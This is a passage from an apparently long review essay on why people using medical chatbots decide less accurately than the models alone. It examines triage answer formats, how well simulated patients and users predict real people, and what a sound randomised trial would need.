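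A summary comparing the user's view with the model's might make it easier to choose between them. Everett and colleagues' trial included such a table but can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had access to it. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first could skip the table, and they scored at least as well as the others. There is even less evidence on general warnings. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested ways of explaining a chatbot's risks to people seeking health information, but it measured their trust and confidence, not whether they relied on the right answers.

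### When ignoring the model is right

Users sometimes reject a correct answer out of sensible caution. In the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, the best groups of laypeople chose the right level of care more often than the weakest language models, so some people would do worse if they always deferred to a model. *ChatBench* users also caught some of the models' mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without help.

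How often people reject a model's advice is a poor measure of how well they judge it. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases. One user rejects only the 30 wrong answers. Another rejects 30 answers at random, of which about 21 are right. Both users have the same rejection rate, but only the first can tell right answers from wrong ones.

To show whether users' scepticism helps, a study has to report their accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The rheumatology students were right in 89% of cases when the model's first suggestion was right, and the trial's figures imply that they were right in 14 of 29 cases (48%) when it was wrong. Because the model was right 71.6% of the time, they scored 77.5% overall. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 87% (0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.48), eight points worse than if they accepted every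 suggestion. At these rates, their scepticism improves accuracy only when the model is right less than about 81% of the time. That threshold would be lower on harder cases, because the 48% comes almost entirely from one case that most of the students could already solve.

Researchers also need to know what people would have answered without the advice, because someone who gives the same wrong answer as a model may have made the mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

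When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Most of the shared errors would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The same comparison for correct suggestions would show how many people adopted the right answer and how many already had it.

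Trust can also change as people use a model more. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 took this into account. They propose giving some participants advice throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it partway through for the rest. Comparing these groups would show whether people learn when to trust the advice or just accept more of it over time.

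Even then, accuracy does not show whether someone had a good reason to reject a suggestion. When ChatGPT-4o suggested the childhood form of arthritis, two of the rheumatology students asked it about the age limit for that diagnosis, then kept their own correct answer. A student who kept the same answer out of stubbornness would have got the same mark, so researchers also need to read the conversations or ask people why they disagreed.

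## Whether the gap is an artefact of the test

The rheumatology students and the participants in the Oxford trial each asked a 2024 model about written cases. A sceptic could argue that such tests create much of the gap, because the models are out of date, nobody taking part is ill, and the answer formats penalise sensible advice. Simulated users would be a cheap way to repeat the tests with current models, but only if they behave like real people.

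### Old models

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and The Star noted that people now use different versions of the chatbots. No published trial appears to have had laypeople assess a medical case with a leading model from 2025 or 2026 while a control group did so without AI. The Chinese trial of DeepSeek compares the model with a search engine, but its registry record gives no results. Breda and colleagues ran SymptomAI on Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave every participant a chatbot, so their study had no control group without AI.

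Outside medicine, the gap has persisted with models newer than those of 2024. Novices in the computer-based biology study could use leading models from 2025, but on most sets of tasks the models alone did better than the novices with access to them.

Better medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions in the Oxford trial. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts when they had the full scenario, so a perfect model could add only about five percentage points. A newer model would have to do better in the conversation, by asking for missing facts or presenting its answer more clearly. Progress on asking for missing facts looks slow, since GPT-5.4 asked about no more than 11% of the vague requests in VagueBench.

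The objection is stronger for the choice of where to seek care, which the Oxford models got right only 56.3% of the time on their own. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that six newer models chose an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the studies used different cases and 24 of the 60 in the newer study accept either of two levels. If current models are that much better, people who follow their advice will benefit. But if people still chose correctly only 43% of the time, the gap would grow from about 13 points to 39.

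### Invented cases

Playing a patient probably makes it easier to describe the problem, because participants can reread the scenario, while a real patient has to notice and remember details such as how fast the pain came on. In this respect, the Oxford trial may understate how much information is lost when laypeople supply the inputs.

Participants given an invented case can't answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. If a model asks whether the pain gets worse when the patient presses on their stomach, someone who is ill can press and find out, but a participant can only guess. Tests with invented cases may therefore underestimate how much a model's questions help. Participants also have less reason than real patients to read a reply carefully or keep asking, so these tests could exaggerate how often people fail to take up what the model tells them.

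The Oxford control group worked from the same scenarios, so these biases affected its members too. Role-play might explain why everyone scored poorly, but it doesn't readily explain why chatbot users were worse at naming conditions than people who mostly searched the web. It could explain that difference only if pretending impaired people who describe symptoms more than people who look them up.

There is some evidence that people pretending to be patients can report a realistic mix of symptoms. *The Average Patient* (2026) analyses questionnaires about post-traumatic symptoms from 69 injured students and 39 uninjured students whom researchers had asked to fake an injury in return for lower tuition fees. Among people with the same total score, the fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the injured students, a difference that could be due to chance. But a questionnaire asks about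 each symptom in turn, whereas someone typing to a chatbot has to decide what to mention.

Studies of people with their own complaints avoid role-play, but nobody has written out the full case, so researchers can't measure the model's accuracy alone or calculate the interaction gap. These studies also need a reliable right answer, and for this SymptomAI had to use the 9% of participants who reported a diagnosis.

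Real patients seem to act on what a chatbot tells them. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, in which a randomly chosen half of some doctors' patients were offered a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time, but added warnings to 69.7% of its general mentions of medication. The offer lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

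Only 17% of the patients used the chatbot. If the offer affected only these users, the changes among them were about 27 and 16 points. These effects are large, but they don't measure how often patients accepted correct answers, because Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the patients needed the prescriptions they went without. Also, everyone in the experiment had already decided to see a doctor.

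*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes another large experiment with real patients. Researchers offered it to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. People who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for an appointment were more likely to say they felt prepared than people who used a basic chatbot. The study had no group without AI, and participants rated their own preparedness, so it can't show whether anyone made a better decision.

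### Letters and free text

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. In a widely reported test, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*) found that it *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than doctors had. It also recommended overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

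The test used 60 written cases, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The prompt told it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

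Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that this format caused many of the errors, and tested this in two studies. In the first, five models answered 17 new cases that language models had written under a doctor's direction. The five models scored 6.4 points higher when they received a patient-style message and could reply freely than when they had to follow the exam format.

The effect was largest in a case about an asthma attack. The researchers kept the case text the same and changed only the answer format, with 25 attempts in each format. When required to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

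The second study reversed the overall result. It used the original 60 cases with six models, and a doctor checked that the patient-style versions kept every fact. The patient-style messages with free replies scored 78.7%, slightly below the 81.8% for the original prompt.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level of care, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
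| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give several reasons for the reversal. The first study used different cases, left measurements out of some messages, and changed the instructions and the answer format at the same time. In the second study, two language models converted each free reply into one of the four letters, which probably lowered the scores. Every free reply that counted as under-triage in the emergency cases had received a C, but many of these replies recommended same-day care, which is more urgent than "within 24 to 48 hours" and less urgent than "now".

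Many replies also left the decision open until the patient had checked something. One emergency case describes a person with type 1 diabetes who may be developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The models typically advised this patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. Across all 720 free replies to patient-style messages, 60% made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. In the four emergency cases, 34 of 48 replies (71%) did so. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted the replies by searching for key phrases.

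A test with a single message can't show whether a reply is safe if it says "be seen today" but adds a check that could send the patient to the emergency department. A patient who does the check and follows the instruction may get there sooner than one told only to "see a doctor tomorrow", but one who reads only "be seen today" may wait too long.

The 52% figure also rests on very few cases. Only four of the 60 cases had emergency care as their sole acceptable answer, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. Each had 16 variants, giving 64 responses. Of these, 33 advised care that was not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. In the version of the asthma case without test results, the patient can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The newer models usually did not choose emergency care for this patient in any format, and never did in the 12 free-text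 attempts. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the replies thought that seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate, so the answer key may be wrong.

The format does not explain every failure. On the original prompt for ketoacidosis without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care in all eight variants where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight where someone did. GPT-5.2 chose it in all 16. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also collected a new reply for each format, so they can't tell how much of the difference between formats came from the advice and how much from the scoring. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

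These findings don't eliminate the interaction gap. Both teams measured only how accurate the models were without users. If a rigid format makes a model score below its real ability, the interaction gap will look smaller than it is. Across all 60 cases, the four formats differed by less than six points, while the Oxford models outscored their users by about 60 points at naming medical conditions.

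The answer format could still have affected the Oxford results on where to seek care. Participants had to turn a free-text reply into one of five options, and only an exact match counted. Someone who had read "be seen today, or go to hospital if it gets worse" could reasonably have hesitated between urgent primary care and the emergency department. But the control group chose from the same five options, and the question about conditions did not require this choice.

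### Whether simulated users predict people

Bean and colleagues at Oxford found that their simulated patients did much better than real participants, and that the simulated results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Researchers have since made larger comparisons of simulated and real users on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase.

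In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer on 165 of these tasks. A GPT-5.2 agent served them all, and succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people often gave only some of these details. Simulated customers also wrote longer and more polite messages. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

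A simulation can look accurate on average even when it predicts individual tasks badly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Lost in Simulation* with 18 tasks, chosen so that an agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the agent averaged a similar 45.2%. But it succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

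Part of this pattern is a statistical effect of choosing tasks by only five simulated attempts each. The agent can often complete a task that it happened to fail all five times. Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded less often.

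A related problem is that simulated patients vary too little. *The Average Patient* had 17 models fill in health questionnaires as patients and compared them with real people who had the same total scores. The models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, real people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of questions, but the models did so for at most 4.5%. A simulated patient with nearly every symptom can't test whether a medical chatbot notices that a symptom is absent. In interviews, giving the model a real person's list of symptoms to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

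A simulation can have these faults and still look convincing. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, asked people to tell simulated patients' replies from human ones, and the participants identified the simulated replies less often than they would have by guessing. A believable message may contain facts that a real patient would have left out.

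Training simulators on real people's messages has had mixed results. It helped in *ChatBench*, but Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or other human behaviour, and these scored only 46.9 to 67.2 out of 100 for resemblance to people. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The trained models had trouble following the detailed instructions for each task, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

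Imitation worked better when the simulator was used to train an assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. After training with an ordinary model playing the user, the assistant beat its untrained version in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. After training with a simulator built from real conversations, it won 58%. This simulator received only a general aim, so it did not have to keep track of order numbers and rules as the simulated customers did.

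The 58% measures which assistant people preferred, not whether they reached the right answer. On a separate benchmark, the better simulator helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. It is therefore uncertain whether the simulator would help with diagnosis, where there is also a right answer.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose replacing simulated patients with prewritten answers to likely questions. A model that asked about glucose would always get the same true reading. This would let researchers test the model's questions fairly cheaply, but it would not show how real patients answer or what they do with the advice.

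### What a sound test would need

A sound test would randomly assign real users to at least three groups. The first would use whatever they normally use, such as a search engine. The second would use a current model as the public gets it, and the third would use the same model with instructions to ask for missing facts. Because the model is the same, any difference between the last two groups would come from the asking. Researchers would also give the model the full cases directly and let it reply in free text, as it does to users.

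The main outcome should be the decision each person makes after the conversation, before any clinician corrects it. Hua and colleagues propose checking whether a model asks key questions first and corrects unsafe plans. Those checks could help explain a result, but a model could pass them all and still leave its user with the wrong answer.

Clarifying questions can also make people read the reply less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) gave 180 people advice on everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Half first answered two clarifying questions. Each person received three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a fault in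 a part of the decision a question had covered.

The replies were paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, and the decisions were minor, so the effect may differ in medicine. If it does hold there, asking questions would reduce input loss but also make people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. A trial that measured only satisfaction would still look successful, so the test needs both cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong.

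It would also need both invented cases and real complaints. Real complaints include few emergencies. At the 0.5% rate assumed in the earlier worked example, about five in 1,000 people with headaches would have a haemorrhage. Researchers can invent as many emergencies as they want, and the invented cases should cover far more than two diagnoses. Several doctors should agree on the acceptable answers, and researchers should report advice that was too cautious separately from advice that was not cautious enough.

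For real complaints, a doctor who hasn't seen the chat could interview each person soon afterwards and write up the full case. This would provide an independent answer to score the person's decision against. Researchers could also give the model the complete description of the case to measure the interaction gap for people who are actually ill.

Such a trial would be expensive. If about 40% of people decide correctly, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. About 240 per group would be enough only if asking questions raised accuracy by about 12 points. Researchers could save money by using simulated users to choose which versions of the model to test, provided they then checked the winner with people.
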